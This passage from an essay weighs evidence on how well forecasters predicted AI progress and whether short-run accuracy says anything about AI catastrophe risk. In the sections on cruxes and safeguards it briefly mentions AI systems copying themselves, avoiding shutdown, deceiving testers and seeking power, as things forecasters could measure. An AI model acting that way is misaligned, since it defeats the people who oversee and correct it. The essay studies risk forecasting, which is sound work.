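The XPT participants made their forecasts before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A later survey had more to go on. About a year ahead, the AI Digest, a publication that follows AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most had worked on AI for five years or less, if at all. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened:

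| Question | At the time | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Hacking-contest tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
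| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on two of the benchmarks, were too optimistic on one and were too cautious on two. Epoch AI judged the OSWorld forecast fairly close based on a best score of 66.3%, but it later corrected that score to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error. The Cybench forecast missed partly because several respondents thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores, since strong hacking ability invites scrutiny.

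Their forecasts of wider effects were worse. Revenue was nearly twice the forecast, partly because the survey's starting figure was too low. That figure, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the real total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, closing 40% of the gap between the forecast and the actual revenue. The rest of the gap arose because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, which few people predicted. Public concern about technology rose far less than the forecasters expected.

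The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its models. They gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium for cybersecurity, 65% for a similar rise for autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to show bad judgement. If the forecast probabilities were correct and the questions independent, all three rises would happen about 12% of the time.

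People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did not do significantly better or worse on the survey than those who expected them later. Accurate benchmark forecasts over one year were therefore no guide to which group was right about the longer run.

Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* attracted 293 forecasters and resolved No. This result is evidence about a particular forecaster only if we know the probability they gave, because a forecast of 5% would score well and one of 80% would score badly.

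### The LEAP panel and other forecasts for 2026

In late 2025 the LEAP panel forecast the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

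A reader commenting on the institute's article pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, which makes the measurement noisy. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while each of the previous top four models had solved one. A system able to solve only 14% of such problems would get five or more right about one time in twenty, and the chance that at least one of several such systems would do so is higher. The panel was probably too cautious, but a single test of this size can't show by how much.

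The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a software task AI can complete, also look likely to be too low. The forecasts were for the end of 2026, but METR's measurement in May was already within half an hour of the experts' and superforecasters' medians. It had also passed the public's median, which the Forecasting Research Institute gives as 3 hours. Progress would have to nearly stop for the other two medians to be right, although a higher measurement also depends on METR being able to test later models.

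Forecasts of AI capabilities may be hard to score, because a benchmark can run out of sufficiently difficult tasks before the forecasts on it resolve. In January 2026, a forecaster who now works at METR predicted that by the end of the year the best system would complete tasks that take a person 24 hours with 50% success. The forecaster gave a 20% chance to less than 15 hours and a 20% chance to more than 40. By early March, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), the same person called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66. The range is so wide because the benchmark has only 19 tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and the model completed 14 of them at least some of the time.

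The same forecaster also made ten predictions about particular tasks, giving five about an 80% chance of being achieved by the end of 2026 and five about 20%. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a review written in August with help from two AI models, concludes that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts. Several systems got a perfect score at the 2026 Olympiad, and AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions. Video and logistics were roughly on track. The easier logistics task was organising a child's birthday party, and the harder one was organising a wedding.

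The probabilities don't look badly wrong. If they were right, about five of the ten predictions would come true by the end of the year. By 13 August, with 60% of the time gone, two had clearly come true, one more probably had, and another was arguable, which is about what one would expect. The author's higher estimate of the pace rests on a judgement of how close the remaining tasks were. The author also notes that tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI.

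Some forecasts have concerned when AI would match the best human forecasters. In October 2025, the best AI model on ForecastBench had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The same article contrasts Nate Silver's guess that AI would need 10 to 15 years to catch up with Tyler Cowen's guess of one or two. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel expected AI to pass the superforecasters' benchmark by 2028. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed.

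In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) explains that parity here means the scores are statistically indistinguishable. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he has changed his mind. Metaculus separately compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals' lead shrank from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, which is too small to be significant. These results don't show when AI will surpass the best humans, so the superforecasters' forecast remains open, but Silver's looks far too slow.

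### Forecasts that were too fast

The best-known forecast of very rapid progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. It is one detailed story rather than a set of probabilities, so a proper scoring rule can't grade it. Co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the most plausible story they could write at that level of detail. The scenario's pace was close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the team began writing.

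In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions and estimated that events had moved at about 65% of the pace in its scenario, based on the predictions that involved numbers. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified reaching 85% by the middle of 2025, and the project counts the actual best as 74.5%. The scenario had companies reaching a $500 billion valuation in June, and OpenAI reached it in October. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

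The graders got 65% by averaging the predictions by category. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%, but seven of the fifteen were about computing power, which the team considers less informative. Progress on time horizons was 0.66 times the predicted pace according to the curve the team originally published, which contained an error, and 1.04 times according to a second curve. One of the graders said in a reply on Second Thoughts that the low grade for how much AI speeds up AI research mostly reflects a change of mind about how large the effect already was, not slow growth since.

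Other people made bolder predictions and missed by more. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* rates mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, during the year, but none did.

Kokotajlo also wrote an earlier forecast, a 2021 account of how the next five years of AI might go. It holds up well according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author helped write the later scenario and so isn't a neutral judge. But AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than Kokotajlo expected, and the rise in AI-generated propaganda that he predicted did not happen.

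### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

The contrast between tests and practical effects is clearest in biology, where the Forecasting Research Institute studied both. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to solve problems that arise in virus experiments. Most said after 2030. But the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had matched such a team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

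A second study asked what AI would do for beginners in a real laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks and minimal instructions to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It assigned them at random to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025. Before the results were known to anyone outside the trial, 77 superforecasters and experts predicted how many novices would complete all three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the median forecasts:

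| Forecasters | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected the models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. Superforecasters came closest, and virologists, who knew the most about the work, were furthest off. This reverses the ranking on the XPT's four AI outcomes, but Parry and colleagues warn against firm conclusions because the groups were small.

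Luck is unlikely to explain the whole error. Based on the percentages, about four of 77 people succeeded with language models and five of 76 without them. If the true success rate with language models had been 16%, as the median superforecaster predicted, four or fewer people would have succeeded less than 1% of the time. Four successes are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, so the models could have helped somewhat. The trial also didn't test any model released after the summer of 2025.

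The two studies are compatible. A system can answer written questions about failed experiments as well as top virologists, while very few beginners with access to such systems complete all three laboratory tasks. Experts had long disagreed about how much laboratory work depends on practical skill that people don't learn from text. These results suggest that such skill matters a good deal, and that someone who predicts a dangerous effect from a forecast test score could be wrong about the effect even if they are right about the score.

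### What a capability question measures

Forecasts of AI capabilities can be checked, but the result is not always clear. The AI 2027 scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified. The AI 2027 team put the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at 74.5%, more than 10 percentage points below the prediction. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) gives the same model 80% and a later one, released in September, 82%. It calls the prediction remarkably close, since these scores are only three to five points lower. Scores like these can depend on how many attempts a model gets and on the software around it.

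The answers to some forecasting questions depend on decisions by the AI companies themselves. The AI Digest survey included a fourth risk category, persuasion, and the median respondent gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise the category's level. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the category from its framework, so nobody could score those forecasts. In the categories that remained, a higher level could reflect a more capable model, a more cautious company or both.

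Wording can also leave it unclear what people were forecasting. In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. It asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030, and reported the answers as probabilities. A commenter on the institute's announcement objected that they might not be probabilities. Someone who is sure that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" could answer 30% without thinking that rapid progress has a 30% chance. The institute agreed to correct a related point by saying that the figures were about which scenario would *best match* reality, not whether any of them would come true.

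The forecast about mathematics papers is similarly ambiguous. *Hurtling through 2026* gave a 20% chance that an AI would write a paper good enough for a top journal. AI did prove theorems of that standard, but several mathematically minded readers doubted that it could explain them well enough for publication. The forecaster had mainly been thinking about the theorems.

### Do the errors share a direction?

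Forecasters' errors on AI benchmarks have mostly been in the same direction, so a listener can't get rid of them by averaging more forecasts. The XPT participants were too low on all four outcomes, the LEAP panel was too low on programming, and the biology experts were too low on the virology test. Forecasters who follow AI professionally also underestimated progress in early 2026. A researcher writing in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) raised their expectations after one generation of coding models exceeded them, and the next generation exceeded the raised expectations too.

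People who expected very fast progress overestimated it in 2025, then, like other forecasters, were surprised by how fast it was in 2026. FutureSearch (2026) tracked when well-known forecasters expected human-level AI. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, and most then moved them later during 2025. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, moved it earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that companies would rather keep than all their human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update moved the team's forecasts slightly earlier still.

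These forecasters read the same news, and the answers to most of their questions depend on the pace of AI progress. A year of fast progress makes dozens of forecasts too low at once, but together they amount to little more than one observation. There have been perhaps three or four such periods since 2022, so the record on AI is much shorter than it looks from the number of resolved questions.

There are good reasons not to correct the superforecasters' forecasts today for the shared error. Multiplying their odds by three would raise their average on the four XPT outcomes from 9.7% to the experts' 24.6%, but that factor comes from close to a single observation. Moving the forecasts of the laboratory trial towards more capable AI would have made them worse. FutureSearch's history also shows that a correction in either direction would have failed in some recent period.

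The forecasters have also been correcting themselves. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters on the LEAP panel raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by 2040 by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, about twice the experts' increase of 0.20. They now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. Someone who tripled the superforecasters' current odds because of their 2022 forecasts would therefore be correcting for the same errors twice.

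Identifying the most accurate individuals is no easier. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. With so much disagreement, some panel members will have expected fast progress. For instance, a quarter of the superforecasters predicted a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030. After a year of fast progress, these people will look skilled whether they understood AI or guessed its speed, just as a gambler who calls one election correctly will score well on fifty questions that depend on the result.

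Linked outcomes also make it harder to show that anyone was badly calibrated. Suppose an expert in 2022 saw a one-in-four chance of very fast progress, and believed that all four XPT outcomes would happen if it came and none would if it didn't. She should have given each outcome 25%. All four happened, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster with her beliefs would see that result a quarter of the time, even though it looks like a serious underestimate. A superforecaster who reasoned the same way but gave each outcome 10% would see it one time in ten. This is some evidence against the superforecasters' 2022 view of AI progress, but not enough to show how large their error was.

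The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one. Many of the other AI questions will depend on the same pace of progress, so even a long list of results could amount to only one or two more independent observations.

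## Does skill on short-run questions extend to catastrophe?

A forecaster's track record supports trust on a new question only as far as that question resembles the ones already scored. Someone with a good record on Spanish elections deserves attention when she forecasts the next one, somewhat less when she forecasts a Brazilian election, and hardly any when she picks a racehorse. The fourth step in the argument for trust depends on AI catastrophe being similar enough to elections and oil prices for the same skill to work. To judge whether it is, a listener has to decide which similarities matter, and philosophers have found that surprisingly hard.

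### The reference class problem

Suppose an insurer wants the probability that a particular 50-year-old man, who smokes and runs marathons, will die within ten years. Smokers his age die at one rate and marathon runners at another, and there may be too few people who do both to give a reliable rate. The reference class problem is that he belongs to all three classes, and the death records don't show which rate is *his* probability.

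The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in a 2007 article, *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, that the problem also affects people who don't define probability as frequency. Someone who thinks of probability as a propensity has to say which features of the man's situation produce the tendency to die, and different lists of features give different propensities. An older definition counts equally possible cases, but the count depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

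Hájek argues that the reference class problem also affects credences, even though a person can hold one without consulting any class. If coherence is the only requirement, she may hold any number she likes, and her number gives nobody else any guidance. Once she lets frequencies shape her credence, she has to choose which frequencies. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees that calling a probability a credence doesn't solve the problem, because the hard question is which objective considerations should constrain the credence.

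Hájek's remedy is to treat every probability as conditional. The man has one probability of dying given that he smokes and another given that he runs, and the two don't conflict. That removes the puzzle about which number is the true one, but the insurer still has to pick one to set the premium. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that making many predictions at once eases the problem, although statistical tools alone cannot solve it for an individual case. Scale may help because, if two classes give different rates for ten thousand customers, the insurer can see from the deaths which rate was closer, but no such comparison is available for AI catastrophe.

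Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against P(doom), applies Hájek's argument to AI. Extinction caused by AI could count as a new technology going wrong, a catastrophe for a whole species, or an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence, and each description suggests a different probability. Some made-up figures illustrate the difference. If there have been 100 major technologies and none has caused human extinction, Laplace's rule gives the next one a probability of 1/102, or about 1%, of doing so. If half the large mammal species died out on the continents humans reached, and AI will be to humans as humans were to mammoths, the probability is 50%.

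Weather and elections have reference class problems too, and people forecast them tolerably well, so such a problem doesn't by itself make an event impossible to forecast. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, but Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, pointed out that a Greek exit would still belong to several familiar classes, including failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the problem is one of degree. They suggest that an estimate of car accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. For AI extinction, the two made-up classes above differ by a factor of fifty, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that no available class has any bearing on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

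### The forecaster who announces an alien landing

Anyone who judges a forecaster faces the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an election forecaster who predicts an alien landing. This forecaster has a superb record in the class "all my forecasts" but no record in the class "forecasts about aliens". They think AI catastrophe is equally unlike anything forecasters have a record on.

The example is persuasive partly because an alien landing is extremely improbable to begin with and the forecaster gives no evidence. Neither feature has much to do with how closely the question resembles her earlier ones. A defender of track records can say that the habits that made her good at elections, such as asking how often this sort of thing happens, would have led her to give aliens a tiny probability, so her announcement is a sign that she has abandoned those habits. If she had forecast a strike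 or a bond price and explained her reasoning, most people would give her record some weight.

The alien example shows that a track record can fail to extend to other questions, but not that it fails for AI. The XPT participants gave lengthy reasons for their forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor read the published reasons and found no quantitative models behind them, mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligent machines. This is a better argument than the alien example because it concerns how the forecasters reached their numbers.

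### The case for a general skill

Defenders of the fourth step think that much of forecasting skill is the same whatever the subject. A good forecaster looks for several reference classes, considers evidence that contradicts her view, and changes her mind by the right amount when news arrives. The defenders therefore expect someone who does this well for questions about ceasefires to do it well for questions about currencies too.

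The best evidence on forecasting skill comes from a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the tournament showed that tracking accuracy can identify people and methods that do substantially better than baselines. One competitor was the Good Judgment Project. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports a correlation of about 0.65 between the accuracy of the project's forecasters in one year and the next. If luck alone had separated good forecasters from bad, the correlation would have been close to zero. The questions covered a wide range of topics in world politics and economics and changed from year to year, so a forecaster could not have kept a high rank by knowing one subject.

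In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. But individuals in both groups failed to beat simple rules, so both groups may have had only modest skill.

How well skill on one kind of question predicts skill on another depends on how strongly performance on the two is correlated. If the correlation between forecasters' accuracy in one year and the next is 0.65, a forecaster who is two standard deviations above average this year, at about the 98th percentile, would be expected to be 1.3 standard deviations above average next year, or at about the 90th percentile. Nobody has measured the correlation between short-run accuracy and accuracy about catastrophes, but if it were 0.1, the same forecaster would be expected to be at only about the 58th percentile on catastrophes.

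Forecasting skill also needs evidence to work with. The best forecaster has no advantage over a sensible beginner at roulette, because neither has any evidence about where the ball will land. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is similar, and that training in forecasting can't make up for a shortage of useful evidence. A defender could answer that even at roulette, skill prevents mistakes, such as believing that red is due after a run of black, and that superforecasters may likewise be less swayed by a vivid story about AI. This is plausible, but a roulette player who avoids such mistakes can rely on a known probability for each slot, and there is no equivalent for AI extinction.

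The Cosmos Institute essay adds that superforecasters achieve their calibration under favourable conditions: short horizons, a history of similar events, and feedback that lets them correct their mistakes.

### Accuracy over longer periods

Most research on human forecasters covers questions that resolve within two years. In one comparison of superforecasters with other participants in an online competition, the average question was open for 214 days. A forecast made in 2022 about extinction by 2100 covers 78 years, more than 130 times as long.

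In 2023, Tetlock and several co-authors published a rare test of long-range forecasts, using judgements that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. They chose slow-moving subjects on which forecasters had a reasonable chance of being right, the spread of nuclear weapons and changes to national borders. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but no better on borders. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues summarize the overall result as showing that, on at least some types of question, experts beat a simple extrapolation of past rates even over 25 years, but were much less accurate than over the first two years.

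This study contradicts the view that forecasting decades ahead is always worthless, but it also suggests that the value of expertise varies between subjects that look similar. The spread of nuclear weapons and the movement of borders are both slow changes in world politics, yet someone who knew only that a forecaster was good at predicting one could easily have been wrong about the other. The experts also had past cases to consult, since countries had acquired nuclear weapons and borders had moved many times before 1988. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which Tetlock co-wrote, says that nobody yet knows how far accuracy falls over the many decades that forecasts of AI catastrophe cover.

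### The direct test

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether XPT participants who were more accurate on short-run questions held distinctive views about long-run risk. Once 38 questions had resolved, it sorted participants into quarters by accuracy and compared each quarter's median estimates of the risks by 2100. It also calculated the correlation between accuracy and belief for each risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concludes that short-run accuracy has so far provided only limited evidence about whose estimates of long-term risk are most credible.

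Short-run accuracy may have no bearing on the risk question. If people's estimates of extinction risk come from temperament, or from whichever argument they heard first, good and bad forecasters will have the same mix of views.

The test may instead have been too weak to detect a real link. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Suppose the real correlation between forecasting skill and beliefs about risk is 0.3. Scores on 38 questions reflect luck as well as skill, which weakens the measured correlation. If only a quarter of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences in skill, the expected correlation falls by half, to 0.15, and the test would miss the link about half the time. The quarter is a guess, but a higher share may be hard to defend because so many of the questions depended on the same few trends.

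The participants may also have been too similar in skill for a link to show easily. More than half were superforecasters, chosen for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, and the averages of the most and least accurate groups were very close. It would be similarly hard to show that height matters in basketball by studying only professionals. If skill varied half as much among the participants as in the general population, a correlation of 0.3 in the population would shrink to about 0.16 among them, and luck would weaken it further.

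On the first set of assumptions, a result like the XPT's has a 95% chance of occurring if there is no link and a 50% chance if there is one. The XPT is the only direct test anyone has run, and its result should move someone who started at even odds only modestly, to about 66% confidence that there is no link.

The correlation between accuracy and worry could also be near zero even if skill matters a great deal. If the right probability is 1%, the skilled forecasters might all say something close to it, while half of the unskilled say 0.01% and the other half say 30%. The skilled would be far more accurate but, on the whole, neither more nor less worried than the rest, so the correlation could miss the difference. It would be a better sign of skill if the most accurate quarter agreed with each other more closely than the others did.

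The institute's measure pools questions about AI with questions about climate and weapons. Domain experts were less surprised than superforecasters by fast progress in AI and more worried about it, so the AI questions alone might show that more worried forecasters were more accurate. That correlation would be weak evidence, because the AI questions amount to little more than one observation, and someone who correctly predicts how fast a technology will advance can still be wrong about whether it will kill people.

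### What the worried and the sceptical disagree about

Short-run questions can show which side is right about catastrophe only if the two sides make different short-run forecasts, and mostly they don't. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports significantly more agreement in the tournament about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk. The median expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. That difference is fairly small given that the two groups' forecasts of extinction risk differed eightfold.

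The institute ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 to find the source of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned participants. Several of these participants also had strong public records on short-run questions, so nobody could settle the disagreement by siding with the good forecasters.

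For eight weeks the participants read, debated online and met in pairs for video calls in which each had to summarize the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, participants could describe each other's arguments well, which counts against the theory that the XPT's two groups disagreed only because they had failed to understand one another. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had begun to take notice after the release of GPT-4, not because of the debate.

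#### The search for a short-run question

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. For the most promising cruxes, participants gave the probability of each answer and said what they would believe about catastrophe if that answer came true.

Rosenberg and colleagues give figures for a concerned participant who starts at 25%. She would fall to 6.2% if the answer to a question were "yes", which has a 20% chance, and rise to 29.7% otherwise. The weighted average, 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7, is 25%, as coherence requires. A matching sceptic starts at 1% and would move to 3.4% or 0.4%. At least half the participants in each group had a question at least about as informative as these examples. Yet even if both people got the answers that brought them closest together, they would still be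 at 6.2% and 3.4%, and the chance of both happening is small.

The gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant was 22.7 percentage points. One of the best questions for narrowing it was whether METR, or a similar group, would find by 2030 that an AI system could do such things as copy itself without human help and avoid being shut down. The two participants expected the answer to reduce the gap to about 21.5 points on average, or by about 5%. Several questions together might narrow it further, but Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the short-run indicators they examined leave most of the disagreement unexplained.

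The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants would learn most from questions about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The sceptics would learn most from questions about lethal technologies and from real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capabilities would change few minds in either group, yet these are the subjects on which forecasters can most easily build a record.

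#### Wider views

Nearly everyone expected AI to become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If a catastrophe requires such systems, dividing each group's final estimate by its figure gives the risk assuming the systems arrive. That risk is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned, so the gap is as wide as before.

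The concerned participants and the sceptics did disagree about when AI would far exceed human ability in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics.

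The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered a thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population or very low well-being. The concerned group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon a disaster could happen and how severe it could be.

Rosenberg and colleagues found broader differences in outlook behind these disputes, though they did not quantify how much of the gap these differences explain. Sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the fate of large mammals after humans arrived, and they were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. The two groups had, in effect, chosen different reference classes. A record on short-run questions can hardly show which choice is better,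 because both lead to similar forecasts on those questions.

One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that trusted peers changing their minds would signal surprising new evidence. It could also mean that participants' estimates depend on their peers' views, in which case estimates from eleven like-minded people provide much less evidence than eleven independent estimates would.

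### Which parts of the forecast a record could support

A forecast of catastrophe combines several predictions, and some of them are closer to questions that resolve than others. In simplified form, the probability is

P(capable AI arrives) × P(safeguards fail, if it does) × P(the harm is catastrophic, if they fail)

Forecasters can build a track record on the arrival of AI capabilities within a few years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. It also recommends looking for early indicators that predict progress further ahead, and says that extending the methods to long-range questions is still an open problem.

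There is small-scale evidence about the failure of safeguards. The Cosmos Institute essay distinguishes *proximate* estimates, such as how often current alignment techniques fail, from the *ultimate* estimate of extinction, and accepts that people can test the first kind. Someone could forecast, for example, whether the next generation of models will deceive its testers, and receive a score within months. But according to the essay, no model connects such results to extinction. During COVID-19, epidemiologists put hospital admissions into models that predicted deaths, then checked the predictions against the deaths that followed, but no one can yet do this for AI. A good record of forecasting how safeguards fail in tests would still be useful, because the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration said that demonstrations of this sort would shift their views.

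*Severity* is the hardest part. Forecasters can build records on ordinary disasters, and the XPT includes such questions that resolve in 2030, among them the number of international health emergencies that kill at least 10,000 people. Both superforecasters and experts predicted about two. But an event that kills a tenth of humanity is some 80,000 times as deadly as that threshold, and the adversarial collaboration suggests that opinions about severity matter a good deal. The sceptics' median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of people within five years was 1%, about eight times their figure for existential catastrophe. The concerned group's median was 32%, little more than one and a half times its figure for existential catastrophe.

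Skill at forecasting capabilities might remove only a little of the total uncertainty. Suppose a listener thinks the probability of arrival is between 50% and 100%, and that each of the other two probabilities is between 1% and 30%. The product could be anywhere from 0.005% to 9%, a factor of 1,800. If a forecaster with a perfect record then convinces her that the probability of arrival is exactly 90%, the product could still be anywhere from 0.009% to 8.1%, a factor of 900.

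The parts also depend on each other. The second factor is the probability that safeguards fail on systems far more capable than today's, so a record from current systems is evidence about it only if failures follow a similar pattern as capabilities grow. A similar inference from one part to the next misled the forecasters in the laboratory trial, who expected models with strong biological knowledge to help novices far more than they did.

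The XPT questions that resolve in 2030 will allow a somewhat better test. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to examine whether people who forecast well over three years also do so over five to eight, and whether the best medium-range forecasters hold different views about existential risk. If accuracy persists over eight years, there will be more reason to expect it to persist over twenty, but there will still be no scored forecast of an existential catastrophe.

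## Scoring forecasts that may never resolve

Scores can be used to reward good forecasters as well as identify them, and the prospect of a reward is meant to make people honest and careful before anyone knows the outcome. This incentive fails for forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid if it happened, and the payment would come decades later if it didn't.

### Payment only if people survive

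Suppose an organiser promises to pay $100 minus 100 times the Brier score in 2100. A forecaster believes that the probability of extinction by then is p, and reports r. She collects only if humanity survives, so her expected payment is

(1 − p) × $100 × (1 − r²)

Her report doesn't affect the first factor, and the last is largest when r is zero, so she does best by reporting zero, whatever she believes. The log score fails in the same way, because its infinite penalty for calling extinction impossible would apply only after extinction, when no forecaster would be left to receive it.

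A catastrophe that leaves most people alive distorts the incentive less. If the event would multiply the forecaster's chance of being paid by s, her best report under the Brier score is ps/(ps + 1 − p), where p is the probability she believes. If she believes 12% and thinks a catastrophe would halve her chance of being paid, her best report is about 6%.

The amounts at stake are tiny, though. A forecaster who believes 3% and reports it gets $99.91 in 2100, nine cents less than if she had reported zero. If money grows at 3% a year, nine cents in 2100 was worth about one cent in 2022. Few people would lie for that amount, or spend a week on the question to earn it. Astral Codex Ten makes a related point about the XPT, where the incentives were modest. It argues that at some stage one has to trust reasonable people with good records to be honest when they have no incentive either way.

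Another possibility is a bet paid in advance. A sceptic gives a worried person $100 now, and the worried person repays an agreed sum in 2100 if humanity survives. At 3% interest, a sceptic who sees no risk would want at least $1,003 back. Someone who sees a 3% risk of extinction would promise up to $1,034. But a disagreement of 0.04 percentage points about the annual interest rate would produce the same difference, so we would learn almost nothing about AI risk from the bet.

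### Paying people to predict each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a way to pay forecasters without waiting for the event:

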